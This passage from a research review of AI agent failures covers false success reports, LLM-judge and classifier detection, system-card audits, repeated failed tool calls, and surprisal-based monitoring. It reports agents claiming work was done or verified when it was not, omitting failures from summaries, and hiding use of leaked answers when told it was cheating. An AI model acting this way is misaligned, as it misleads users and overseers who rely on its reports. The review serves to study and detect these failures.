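| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% | 6% |

A user who reads "your refund has been processed" wants to know how likely the claim is to be false. That probability is

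F / (F + T)

where F is the number of false successes and T is the number of successful runs in which the agent claimed success. F is 616. Advani doesn't give T, but it can't exceed the 8,146 successful runs, so at least 7% of the claims were false.

In telecom, both the simulated customer and the agent can check the state. Advani suggests that this may discourage false claims, but only as a hypothesis, because there is just one such domain, with 15 false successes. The search phrases may also suit telecom less well, since they would match "your reservation is confirmed" but not "your data should work now". Even so, if every ambiguous telecom case were a false success, the share would be 21%, less than half the share in the other domains.

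False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2, 30–35% for the two Claude models, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, with the other models falling within that range. Qwen's reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had. Advani concludes that reasoning offers no protection, but one model's reasoning is weak evidence for that.

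The false-success label also covers accurate reports of mistaken actions. Suppose an agent refunds the wrong item and then writes that the refund has been processed. The message accurately describes the agent's action, but the run counts as a false success because the database doesn't match the expected state. Advani doesn't separate such cases from claims of refunds that never happened. A tester could do so by comparing each claimed action with the log of tool calls.

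Advani also analysed older recordings from AppWorld, whose agents write "success" or "fail" into a database when they finish, so nobody has to infer the claim from a message. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs, which never wrote "fail" in 2,602 finished runs. In the other two, agents claimed success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status. The agents used older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder), so this figure is mainly of historical interest.

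### Language-model judges and a word-frequency classifier

A company often has no record of the correct final state for each real request, so it may ask another language model to read the transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini in this role on tau2-bench. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, and many scores were close to chance.

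Advani's explanation is that confident language misleads the judges, which were much more likely to recognise a failure when the agent admitted it. When Advani compared false successes with honest failures, the judges' AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30. A judge that recognised both as failures would score about 0.5.

Confident wording can't be the whole explanation, though. Removing the closing message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64, and slightly lowered DeepSeek-R1's. Giving Sonnet the list of expected actions, with the closing message left in, raised its AUROC to 0.63. So Sonnet couldn't reliably tell whether the agent had met the requirements, even with them in the prompt. All five judges are well behind the best current models, which may do better.

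Advani also trained classifiers on word frequencies, weighting each word or pair of words by how often it appears in a run and how rare it is in other runs. The main version reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks absent from the training data.

This classifier can learn which phrases tend to accompany failure in a particular setting, but it can't check whether a refund exists. A simpler version scored 0.85 on unseen tasks but only 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the score to 0.83. In another test, GPT-4o turned 50 honest failures into false successes by rewriting their closing messages as confident claims of success. The main classifier rated only 10 of them as more likely than not to be false successes.

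The 0.83 may also be too high because of how Advani chose the cases. Every false success contains a claim phrase and no admission phrase, but the successful runs didn't have to meet this condition. A successful run may well contain "I cannot", for example if the rules required the agent to refuse. The classifier can then rule it out as a false success from those words alone. "I cannot", "unable to" and "to a human" are among the classifier's thirty most useful features.

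Advani checked for this problem by removing those thirty features, which lowered AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.939. Without the closing message, AUROC was still 0.924. But these checks seem to have used the same tasks for training and testing, so the classifier could have learned which tasks agents usually fail. A fairer test would compare the false successes only with successful runs whose closing messages meet the same condition.

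The practical advantage over the judges is also unclear. Advani reports that when each method flags 10% of runs, the classifier catches 72% of false successes and the best judge 13%. However, the two figures seem to come from different mixtures of runs. The share of false successes in a test set equals

flag rate × precision / recall

where precision is the share of flags that are right and recall is another name for the hit rate. For the classifier, this gives 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72, or about 7%. For the judge, it gives 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13, or about 45%. If 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can catch only 22% of them. The comparison by AUROC avoids this problem, because AUROC doesn't depend on the mixture.

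On AppWorld, a similar classifier reached 0.95 using only the sequence of tool calls, but the task was easier and less useful. The classifier separated false claims of success from admitted failures, which the status field already does. The data contained no successful runs, so the result doesn't show that the classifier can tell false claims of success from true ones. The judges' best score on AppWorld, 0.54, is also uninformative, because even a perfect judge would score about 0.5 when every run has failed.

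A classifier like this could help a company decide which transcripts to review first. At the 10% setting, half of its flags are wrong, so someone still has to compare each flagged claim with the environment. When the correct result can be computed, as with the 500 bottles, the harness can run that check before it lets the agent finish.

### Robots that misjudge their own success

In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) had four models control a simulated household robot through tools for looking around, moving, grabbing and placing. In the first task, the robot had to put a mug, a box and a cube on a shelf. In the second, it had to swap the mug and the cube, which requires putting one of them down somewhere else first. The agent ended each run by reporting whether it had succeeded, and the simulator supplied the true state.

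| Model | Shelf task: success | Swap task: success | Reports after failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | No failures |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% | 75.5% | Always claimed success |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 80% | 66.2% | Sometimes claimed success |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 44.4% | Sometimes claimed success |

DeepSeek failed about 75 of its 306 swaps and reported success each time. Claude made no false claims, but it had only 34 runs and none failed, so they don't test whether it reports failures accurately. The DeepSeek and Qwen models were also compressed to run on local hardware, which may have worsened their performance.

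Some agents refused to start the swap because they believed they had already done it. The swap always came after the shelf task, so they may have confused the two. One call to the look-around tool could have shown where the objects were.

A false report can also affect later runs. The system saved each report to a searchable memory, labelled with the agent's belief about whether it had succeeded. As memories accumulated, Qwen's success on the swap fell slightly, and Shaji and colleagues suspect that wrongly labelled memories caused the drop. The results on memory's overall effect were inconclusive, but labelling reports with the simulator's result instead of the agent's belief would remove this risk.

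### What recent system cards report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which describes the developer's tests of the new models, includes a measure of how often a model's final report contradicts what it did. In training environments the models shared, an automatic classifier flagged 0.59% of Claude Opus 4.6's episodes and 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's. The classifier flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher. These percentages are shares of all episodes, so they aren't comparable with Advani's 36%, which is a share of failures. In a separate audit with simulated scenarios, Mythos 5.1 also made fewer false claims of completion than earlier models.

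Everyday use produces more varied errors. For the June 2026 card on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had Claude search 886 internal uses of a nearly final Mythos 5 for serious mistakes. In 16 of them, Mythos 5 reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. In 41, it stated an unverified guess as fact, and in three it invented details.

The same card describes a test of reporting alone. Anthropic gave models the transcript of a coding session with clear signs of failure, such as failing tests, and asked for a summary. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an analysis of the card, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left out the problems in 65.2% of cases, Opus 4.6 in 51.9%, Mythos 5 in 6.0% and Opus 4.8 in 3.7%. Anthropic chose sessions in which the original model had misled the user, so the test is harder than ordinary work in that respect. But the transcripts are shorter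 than those of similar failures in real use, which may make the problems easier to spot.

### Why an agent makes a false report

The final state and the closing message can't show why a report is false, but the tool log and the model's reasoning give some evidence.

| Explanation | In the stock example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never checked | It doesn't look up the stock after ordering | No tool call reads the final state |
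| It checked and misread | It reads the new total in the wrong unit | It gives the wrong total when asked |
| It knew and misreported | It works out that product eleven has 940 bottles and leaves this out | Its reasoning mentions the problem, but its message doesn't |

A false claim of success is easiest to establish when the agent never ran the check it claimed to have run. In one of Anthropic's examples, Mythos 5 changed a reporting workflow, ran several static checks and told the user that the workflow was "verified end-to-end". It had never run the workflow, which failed as soon as the user tried it. The model may have expected the workflow to run, but its claim to have verified it was false, and the transcript contained the evidence for this before the user tried the workflow.

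Some cases fall between not checking and misreading. Another user asked Mythos 5 to monitor a software release, and it reported no increase in errors after searching the logs for only one type of error. The search result was accurate, but 77,000 errors had accumulated under other names.

It is harder to tell whether an agent misread the evidence or knowingly misreported it. In the coding-summary test, the prompt already contains the evidence of failure, so a model that leaves the failure out of its summary can't have done so for lack of a check, but it may have overlooked the evidence. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) reports that agents hide failures and claim to have done things they haven't, and compares them to employees who hide bad news from a manager. Contradictory evidence in the transcript isn't enough to establish deception, because agents often fail to register what they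 have read.

An agent may also report success just to end the run. *Done, But Not Sure* found agents that claimed success after making no progress, and notes that they might have misjudged the state or used the report as a default way to exit. Their behaviour couldn't distinguish between these explanations. The AppWorld agents that never wrote "fail" might also have used their reports as a default way to exit.

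The strongest evidence that models knowingly misreport comes from a test in Anthropic's June card, in which models came across leaked answers. When the instructions called using such answers "cheating", all the Claude models became less likely to mention having used them. Misreading can't easily explain this, since only the instructions had changed, and with them the incentive to report. In the vast majority of cases, the models admitted using the answers when asked directly afterwards.

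A model's reasoning can also reveal that its report differs from what it believes, as when Lv and colleagues' model wrote that a tool was unavailable and then made up an answer. But the reasoning doesn't always show the model's uncertainty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Probes of a model's internal activations may help detect such cases.

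The wholesaler could adapt Anthropic's test by giving copies of the agent the same transcript, which clearly shows the 940 bottles, and asking each for a final report. Half of the copies would also read that the manager is strict about over-ordering. If those copies mentioned the surplus less often than the others, at least some of them probably noticed it and left it out.

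## Finding out why an agent repeats what has failed

Suppose an update renames one argument of the wholesaler's stock tool. The agent asks about product eleven with the old argument, gets an error that includes the new name, and sends the same call four more times. The agent may be copying its own earlier text, or it may have overlooked the error. Its harness may have dropped the error from the transcript, or training may have taught the agent that this call nearly always works. A clearer error message would help with only some of these causes.

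Some repetition is correct, since an agent should usually retry after a timeout and may have to check a slow job many times. Counts of repetition therefore depend on how it is defined. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts the same call with the same arguments on three or more consecutive turns, which occurred in 12.4% of samples for one model and 28.9% for another. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, also require the call to return the same result as before, so a status check that returns something new doesn't count. Both definitions miss an agent that varies the arguments, like the Qwen model that Toh and colleagues saw trying new search patterns with a tool that no longer performed searches.

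### When the record of a failure encourages repetition

A harness normally appends a failed call and its error message to the transcript, on the assumption that the model will then avoid the call. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested this assumption by measuring corrective gain, which is how much less probable a failed call becomes once its failure is in the transcript:

G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C, a, o_fail)

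C is the transcript before the attempt, a is the failed call, and o_fail is the error message. If G is negative, the record has made the call more probable. G is measured in nats, and one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

The record adds two things to the transcript: the text of the call, which the model may copy, and the news that the call failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral observation, o_neutral, which acknowledges the call ("Call recorded.") without indicating whether it worked. The change in probability then splits into two terms:

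copying = log P(a | C, a, o_neutral) − log P(a | C)

meaning = log P(a | C, a, o_fail) − log P(a | C, a, o_neutral)

−G = copying + meaning

The copying term measures the effect of the call's presence alone, and the meaning term measures what the error message adds. If the model understood the error and acted on it, the meaning term would be strongly negative.

Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars. Each failed call was a correct call with one mistake introduced, such as a missing argument, so every model saw the same mistakes. The gain was negative for all six models and averaged −17.4 nats, or −1.03 nats per token, which means that each token of the failed call became about 2.8 times as probable on average. Copying accounted for 83% of the effect. The error message accounted for the rest, so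 it also made repetition more likely, perhaps because it named the tool and the argument again. On average, the models were slightly more likely to repeat the call after the error message than after an invented message saying that the call had worked.

Three of the models also repaired short Python programs, and the effect per token was about the same. In this task, the error message did make the models slightly less likely to repeat the failed program, but their tendency to copy it was much stronger.

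A large change in probability matters little if the call remains improbable, so Gumaan compared the failed call with the correct one and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. When the models always chose the most probable token, they wrote the failed call in an average of 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it. The smallest model repeated the call in 43% of cases, while Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B never did.

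Nobody has shown that large models respond this way. Within each model family, the effect was weaker in the larger model, mainly because it copied less. A line through the six results reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but this estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion when one model at a time is left out, and Gumaan advises against relying on it. Anyone who can read token probabilities from a larger open-weight model could repeat the measurement, which needs only a few hundred passes through the model.

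### Changing what the agent sees after a failure

If copying is the cause, removing the text of the failed call should help more than improving the error message. Gumaan removed 76% of the effect by replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong, such as "create_event, an argument was badly formatted". A bare note that the first attempt had failed worked at least as well. A longer error message that named the right argument made no measurable difference, and neither did an instruction not to repeat failed calls. Quoting the failed call inside the error message, as Python often does with a faulty line, made repetition slightly more likely.

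Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, carry out 24 tasks with up to six steps each. One condition kept the ordinary transcript, but the harness blocked the last token of any call that had already failed, so the model could begin the call the same way but had to end it differently.

| What the harness did | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failure | Runs that ended in a loop |
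|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Added "do not repeat" | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Described the failure without the call | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Banned failed calls | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Described the failure and banned the call | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Deleted the failed attempt | 33% | 80% | 67% |

Deleting the failed attempt was the worst option, because it restored the transcript that had produced the mistake. The model always chose the most probable token, so it wrote the same call again. With random sampling, it would sometimes have written something else. Gumaan concludes that the transcript must change after a failure, and that the change should be something other than the failed call.

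Less repetition did not mean more success. The ban stopped most exact repeats, but the model solved no more tasks with it. In one run, the model got round the ban by sending the same faulty call with part of the error message attached as an extra argument. Gumaan's second count of repeats, which ignores the order of arguments, would miss this too. The instruction not to repeat had no clear effect on repetition, since the fall from 31% to 24% could easily be chance, but the model solved four more tasks with it. Gumaan offers no firm explanation for this. About 18% of the model's actions were prose where the harness expected a call, a problem that no change to the failure record can fix.

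### Whether to clear the transcript

In *Why Retrying Fails*, Yang (2026) gives the opposite advice, to clear the transcript before every retry. Yang calls the problem context contamination: a failed attempt stays in the transcript and makes the next one more likely to fail. In Yang's model, the first attempt succeeds with probability p_0 and each later attempt with a lower probability p_1, so the chance of success within K attempts is

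1 − (1 − p_0)(1 − p_1)^(K − 1)

One coding agent solved 76.1% of its tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If each attempt had an independent 76.1% chance of success, the agent would have solved 98.6% within three. The actual figure fits if each retry after a failure had an 11.3% chance. Assuming eight steps per task, Yang calculates that contamination from failed attempts made each step of a retry 7.1 times as likely to fail as a step of the first attempt.

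The close fit is weak evidence, because one adjustable number can always be made to match one result. A simpler explanation for the low success of later attempts is that the tasks left after a first failure tend to be the hard ones. Yang's own comparison supports this, because two other agents also fell far short of the prediction even though they started afresh on every attempt, so nothing could contaminate their transcripts. One solved 49.5% of tasks within five attempts, compared with the 86.7% expected if attempts were independent. The proof that clearing the transcript helps also assumes that contamination lowers the chance of success.

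Chen and colleagues found evidence in a larger model that a record of past calls can keep an agent from repeating them. They took 300 transcripts from Qwen3-8B and sampled its next action with and without the record of its latest completed call. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples when the record was present and 48.8% when it was missing. The calls were not limited to ones that had failed.

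This seems to contradict Gumaan's measurements, but the mistakes in the two studies came from different sources. Gumaan wrote the mistakes, so the models were unlikely to make them before seeing them in the transcript. Chen and colleagues used calls that the agent had chosen itself, and an agent that loses the record of such a call is likely to choose it again. The results from Gumaan's 24 tasks fit this explanation. In those tasks the model made its own mistakes, and it repeated them far less often with the full record than with none. So a harness should probably keep some record of the failure, and for small models that record should leave out the text of the call.

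### When the record goes missing

A harness can also remove the record by accident when it summarises a long history. Chen and colleagues studied this in CodeGym, whose tasks require many tool calls. In one, the agent had to find servers on a grid and mark each as visited. It ran the same search three times without marking the server it had found, so each search returned the same server.

In 29.0% of runs with the full history, Qwen3-8B repeated at least one call and got the same result. That share rose to 57.3% when the harness summarised the history at 4,096 tokens, and to 64.7% at 2,048 tokens. Summaries also increased repetition in three Gemini models, although that comparison includes only runs long enough to need a summary.

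Lost records explain only part of the repetition. In a quarter of the summarised runs, Qwen3-8B repeated a call that still appeared verbatim in its transcript. Summaries that kept an explicit list of past calls hardly helped. With a blocker that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result, the model still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker.

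Training worked better. Chen and colleagues paired each repeated call with the agent's next non-repeating action in the same run, and trained the model to prefer that action. This reduced the share of runs in which Qwen3-8B looped from 57.3% to 6.1%, but the model solved hardly any more tasks. For Qwen3-32B, the share of runs with loops fell from 38.5% to 12.9%, and the success rate rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

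### When the agent overlooks that nothing happened

An agent can't respond to a failure it hasn't noticed, and on a web page the only sign may be that the screen looks the same as before. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took recorded runs and replaced the screen that followed an important action with the screen from before it, so the action seemed to have had no effect. They then asked models for the next step. In one case, an agent had tried to switch from a chat with Mike Chen to one with Mark Johnson. The screen still showed Mike's chat, but the agent sent Mike a message about Mark's password.

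Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted as if the previous step had worked in 20.5% of cases, the lowest rate among the models tested. The highest rate was 56.4%, for two Llama models with 70 billion parameters. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better. A language model scored the answers, and in a check of 160 cases across the benchmark it agreed with human labels about 76% of the time.

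Carrying on regardless is the more dangerous error, but the same oversight can also make an agent repeat itself. Some agents repeated the previous action with word-for-word the same reasoning, as if they had never tried it. Zhang and colleagues gave such answers partial credit, because one retry is sensible if the page was slow to load. But an agent that doesn't register its earlier attempts has no basis for deciding when to stop retrying.

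The harness could compare the two screens and add a note that nothing changed. If the agent then stops repeating the action, it had probably overlooked the result. If it continues, it may have read the note but kept its old belief, as in belief inertia.

### When the agent's tests can't prove it wrong

An agent may try something different each time and still repeat the same mistaken assumption. If the wholesaler's agent doubts the figure of 40 and calls the stock tool again, it gets 40 again, whether the tool counts bottles or cases. A useful test would give one result if the tool counts bottles and another if it counts cases. For example, the agent could look up a product whose number of bottles it knows from a delivery note.

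In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often models choose tests that could refute their guess. They adapted an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. The player sees three numbers that obey a hidden rule, guesses the rule, proposes three more numbers and learns whether they obey it too. Suppose the player sees 2, 4, 6 and guesses "rising even numbers", but the true rule is "any rising numbers". Both 8, 10, 12 and 1, 2, 3 would get a "yes", but only 1, 2, 3 would show that the guess is wrong, because it includes odd numbers.

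For each model, the researchers divided the number of tests that contradicted its current guess by the number that fitted it. Qwen3-32B, when it reasoned before answering, had a ratio of 0.14, or about one contradicting test for every seven that fitted, and found the rule in 41% of games. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a ratio of 0.66 and found the rule in 73%. Across models, a higher ratio was associated with finding the rule more often.

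But the ratio is an imperfect measure of bias. If the true rule is narrower than the guess, a test that fits the guess can still refute it. Better reasoning can also raise success without raising the ratio. When Qwen3-32B answered without reasoning, it had a higher ratio, 0.50, but found the rule in only 33% of games.

Two prompts from research on people increased the number of contradicting tests in most cases. In one, the model had to change a property of its last example to the opposite. In the other, it had to look for two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement. Jhaveri and colleagues report that such prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%, but these figures match the averages for only the six models that reasoned before answering. For the five that didn't, the first prompt raised average success from 19% to 25% and the second lowered it to 13%. The prompts seem more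 useful for agents that reason.

### When training rarely rewarded switching

An agent may also persist because its usual method nearly always worked in training. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this in a text game where the best choice is known exactly. A key normally opens a chest 80% of the time. In a small share v of games the lock has changed, so the key never works and another tool, such as a hammer, does. After k failures with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

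v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2^k)

If v is 5%, this probability is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. With only one attempt left, switching is better once the probability exceeds about 44%. The agent should therefore try the key again after one failure and switch after two.

The researchers trained small models on recorded games, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for leaving the room in time. If the recorded games showed the switch often enough, reinforcement learning improved the models' decisions after both one failure and two. The probability they gave the hammer fell from 22% to 10% after one failure and rose from 56% to 77% after two. Rewarding success therefore didn't, in general, make the models keep repeating a failed action.

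However, none of 90 training runs learned to switch from the key to the hammer when the recorded games showed the switch in at most one of 232 decisions after two failures. Reinforcement learning made the switch even rarer, because the models kept earning rewards with the key and almost never tried the hammer.

The algorithm compares attempts at the same puzzle as a group, so it learns to switch only from groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins. A training run had an even chance of learning the switch when the researchers expected it to include about 35 such groups. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that appeared once in 232 decisions.

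These models had at most 85 million parameters and knew only this game, so the figure of 35 won't carry over to commercial agents. In a preliminary test, habit had a similar influence on single decisions by OLMo-3-7B, a model trained on ordinary text. After one failure, OLMo switched tools 95% of the time when its initial preference for the usual tool was weak, but 74% of the time when that preference was strong. OLMo couldn't play whole games reliably enough for the researchers to repeat the training experiment with it.

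As with tool names learned in training, editing the transcript won't remove such a habit, but renaming the tools can reveal it.

### Evidence that stronger models correct themselves

Stronger models also repeat themselves, but they often recover when the task is easy. On the easy tasks in *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro looped in 13% of tasks and recovered in 62% of those. On the hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best recovery rate, at only 12%.

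The best evidence of correction comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which players have to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played and compared them with published runs by models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted a mistake only when a player had accepted a wrong rule, not merely considered it. In 119 successful runs, the models later corrected 451 of 593 such mistakes, or 76%. People corrected 11 of 15, or 73%.

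The similar percentages don't establish that models and people are equally good at this. With only 15 human cases, the true rate for people could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 89%. The researchers could also find the models' conclusions in their notes and code, whereas people leave many thoughts unspoken.

Both figures come only from players who finished the game. Players who hold on to an important wrong rule are less likely to finish, so leaving out failures probably raises the correction rate. Liu and colleagues left out only six failed model runs with the three harnesses they analysed, but 50 of the 125 runs came from a set already selected for success. They also excluded runs without these harnesses, which help models store what they have seen or test their ideas about the rules. In the benchmark's standard interface, GPT-6 Astra finished only 12 of the 25 games. The 76% therefore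 applies to strong models with good support, and we can't infer from it how often a typical agent corrects itself. It does show that current models can abandon many wrong conclusions during a long task.

Agents can also abandon a correct rule. In the standard interface, GPT-6 Astra abandoned 55 of the 221 rules it had correctly recognised. With a harness that preserved more of its reasoning, it abandoned 4 of 132, though the public records from that harness also show less of what the model had understood. Prompting an agent to doubt its assumptions could make this error more common, so testers should count abandoned correct rules as well as corrected mistakes.

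### Telling the causes apart

The most direct test is resampling, in which the tester restarts the model from a point in the recorded transcript, here just before the repetition. The tester changes one thing, runs the original and changed versions several times each, and compares how often the agent repeats itself. Several causes can act at once, so a change that reduces repetition without ending it may still reveal one of them.

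| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent repeats a call exactly, though the error is in the transcript | Copying, especially in a small model | Replace the call with a description of the failure |
| Repetition starts after the harness summarises or deletes history | Missing record | Put the record back |
| The agent retries as if for the first time | Overlooked result | Add a line saying that nothing changed |
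| The calls vary but rest on the same assumption | Tests that can't refute the guess | Ask for a test that would give a different result if the guess were wrong |
| The agent returns to a familiar tool even in a fresh run | Habit from training | Give the tools unfamiliar names |
| The agent retries after a timeout | Possibly none, since a retry may be right | Check how often retries succeed |

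## Measuring surprise from token probabilities

Resampling can show why an agent went wrong, but it takes many extra runs and happens after the agent has made the mistake. A harness could instead look for a warning during the run by checking the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of each tool result. If a result contradicts what the model expected, some of these probabilities should be low.

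### Computing the surprisal of a result

The tester gives the model the transcript up to the end of the tool's result, in the same format that the agent saw. At each position, the tester looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next and takes its negative logarithm. For a result o with n tokens, following a transcript c, the total surprisal is

S(o) = −Σ log p(o_j | c, o_1, …, o_{j−1})

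where the sum runs over all n tokens. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Long results have higher total surprise, so testers often divide by the number of tokens. But one odd token among hundreds of brackets and common words can have little effect on the average. *TRACER* (2026), which scores customer-service conversations, therefore averages only over tokens that carry content. Another option is to score each field separately, which also shows where the surprise occurred.

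In an invented example, a bank's tool normally returns a field called "balance" with a four-digit number. After an update, the field is called "amount", which the model gave a probability of 0.002. The surprisal of that name is −ln 0.002, or 6.2 nats. The model can't predict the customer's balance, so it gives each digit a probability of 0.1, and the four digits have a total surprisal of 9.2 nats.

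| Result | Field name | Four digits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "balance", correct number | 0.01 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| "balance", wrong number | 0.01 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| "amount", correct number | 6.2 | 9.2 | 15.4 |

Surprisal flags the new format, which may be harmless, but not the wrong number. The digits also have higher surprisal than the new name, even though they contain no warning.

### Subtracting the expected uncertainty

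The model's own uncertainty shows how much surprisal to expect at each position. This quantity is the entropy,

H_j = −Σ p_j(v) log p_j(v)

summed over every possible token v. Excess surprisal is the difference, added up over the result:

D(o) = Σ (s_j − H_j)

where s_j is the surprisal of token j. If all ten digits are equally likely, each has an entropy of 2.3 nats, which cancels its surprisal exactly. For the field name, suppose the model gave "balance" 0.99 and five other names 0.002 each. The entropy is then only 0.07 nats, so "amount" has an excess of 6.1. The new format now stands out clearly, but the wrong number still looks the same as the correct one.

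G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, divide the excess by the entropy. They appended single tokens of varying probability to a text and measured how uncertain Llama-3.1-70B became about the next token. The relative change in entropy rose roughly in line with this ratio, so a surprising token tends to make the model less certain about what follows. If used to flag surprise, though, the ratio would be unstable where the entropy is close to zero; "Amount", for example, would score about 85.

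The correction works only for text that the model didn't write. When a model samples its own next token, the average surprisal equals the entropy by definition, so the excess averages zero whether the text is right or wrong. A tool's output comes from outside the model, so its excess can differ from zero. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a monitor based on the excess can't detect a model confidently repeating itself, because surprisal and entropy are then both near zero. On artificial token streams, such a monitor raised an alarm for 63% of the healthy streams and only 42% of the confident loops.

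Without the correction, surprisal mixes two things. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove that, for an ideal predictor,

expected surprisal = I(o; θ | h) + H(o | h, θ)

Here h is the history and θ is the set of hidden facts about how the environment works. The first term is what the observation reveals about those facts, and the second is noise that would remain even if the predictor knew them all. An agent rewarded for finding surprisal can therefore get stuck watching random noise, which is known as the noisy TV problem. The two terms add up to the predictor's entropy, so subtracting the entropy from the surprisal removes both. If the excess stays positive, the environment is probably behaving in a way to which the model assigned low probability.

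### A baseline and a running sum

Real models predict imperfectly, so the average excess for ordinary results may not be zero and will differ between tools. The tester can record the excess for a few hundred normal calls to each tool, then calculate z, the number of standard deviations by which a new result's excess is above or below that tool's mean. The normal calls should come from similar points in a run, because results become easier to predict as the transcript fills with examples.

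Calibration can matter more than the choice of score. Ettifouri and colleagues built a second monitor, which combines uncertainty with a measure of repetition, and applied it to a small model's answers to maths problems. With a badly chosen baseline, it flagged 93% of answers. After they set the baseline from healthy answers, about 60% of the answers it flagged were failures, compared with 38% of all answers.

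Single results are also noisy. In simulations in *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025), the surprisal of single observations spiked erratically even while the system was learning steadily, and plain running totals mostly just drifted in one direction. A running sum that can't fall below zero avoids some of this:

A_t = max(0, A_{t−1} + z_t − k)

The alarm sounds when A_t reaches a threshold h. This is a form of the CUSUM method, which *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) credits to Page (1954). Suppose k is 0.5 and h is 4. If a lasting change raises z to 2, the sum rises from 0 to 1.5, 3.0 and then 4.5, so the alarm sounds on the third call. A single spike to z = 3 raises the sum from 0 to only 2.5, and it falls back to 0 over the next five ordinary calls. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but delays the alarm when there is a real change.

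However, language models learn from the transcript. After seeing "amount" once, the model may expect it next time, so a lasting change can look just like a single spike. The chest game by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, in which the key works 80% of the time unless the lock has changed, shows why this happens even to an ideal observer. If 5% of locks have changed, the numbers after each failure are:

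| Failures so far | Surprisal of the latest failure | Probability that the lock has changed | Accumulated evidence for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 nats | 21% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.0 nats | 57% | 3.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 nats | 87% | 4.8 |

Surprisal falls as the observer becomes more certain that something has changed. The values in the last column don't fall, because they compare two fixed hypotheses. A failure is five times as likely with a changed lock as with a normal one, so each failure adds ln 5, or 1.6. CUSUM in its original form adds up log ratios like these. The changed tool's behavior is rarely known in advance, so a harness usually can't calculate these ratios. But it can keep one side of the comparison fixed by scoring every new result against a transcript saved before the suspected change, so that "Amount" stays surprising however often it appears.

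### The nearest direct test

Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, measured the surprisal of faulty tool results in the retail part of tau2-bench. They replaced one order record with an error message, gave the order a false but legal status, or swapped its payment identifier for one that didn't belong to the customer. Qwen3-8B then scored each result twice, once after the tool's schema alone (the description of its format) and once after the whole transcript as well. They called the difference the gap:

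G = S_transcript − S_schema

with both terms averaged per token. The transcript made all 53 true records easier to predict, so G was negative for each. A contradiction should bring it closer to zero. The table counts the cases in which the faulty result scored higher than the true one in the same place.

| Fault | Cases | Higher surprisal from the schema alone | Higher gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | 53 | 53 | 45 |
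| False order status | 46 | 25 | 26 |
| False payment identifier | 37 | 18 | 30 |

The error message always stood out. The false identifier raised the gap in 30 of the 31 cases where the true one appeared earlier in the transcript, and in none of the six where it didn't. The false status stood out little more often than chance. To recognize that it was wrong, the model would have had to draw an inference from the customer's description of the order. In the bank example, surprisal could therefore reveal a wrong balance if an earlier result had already stated the right one.

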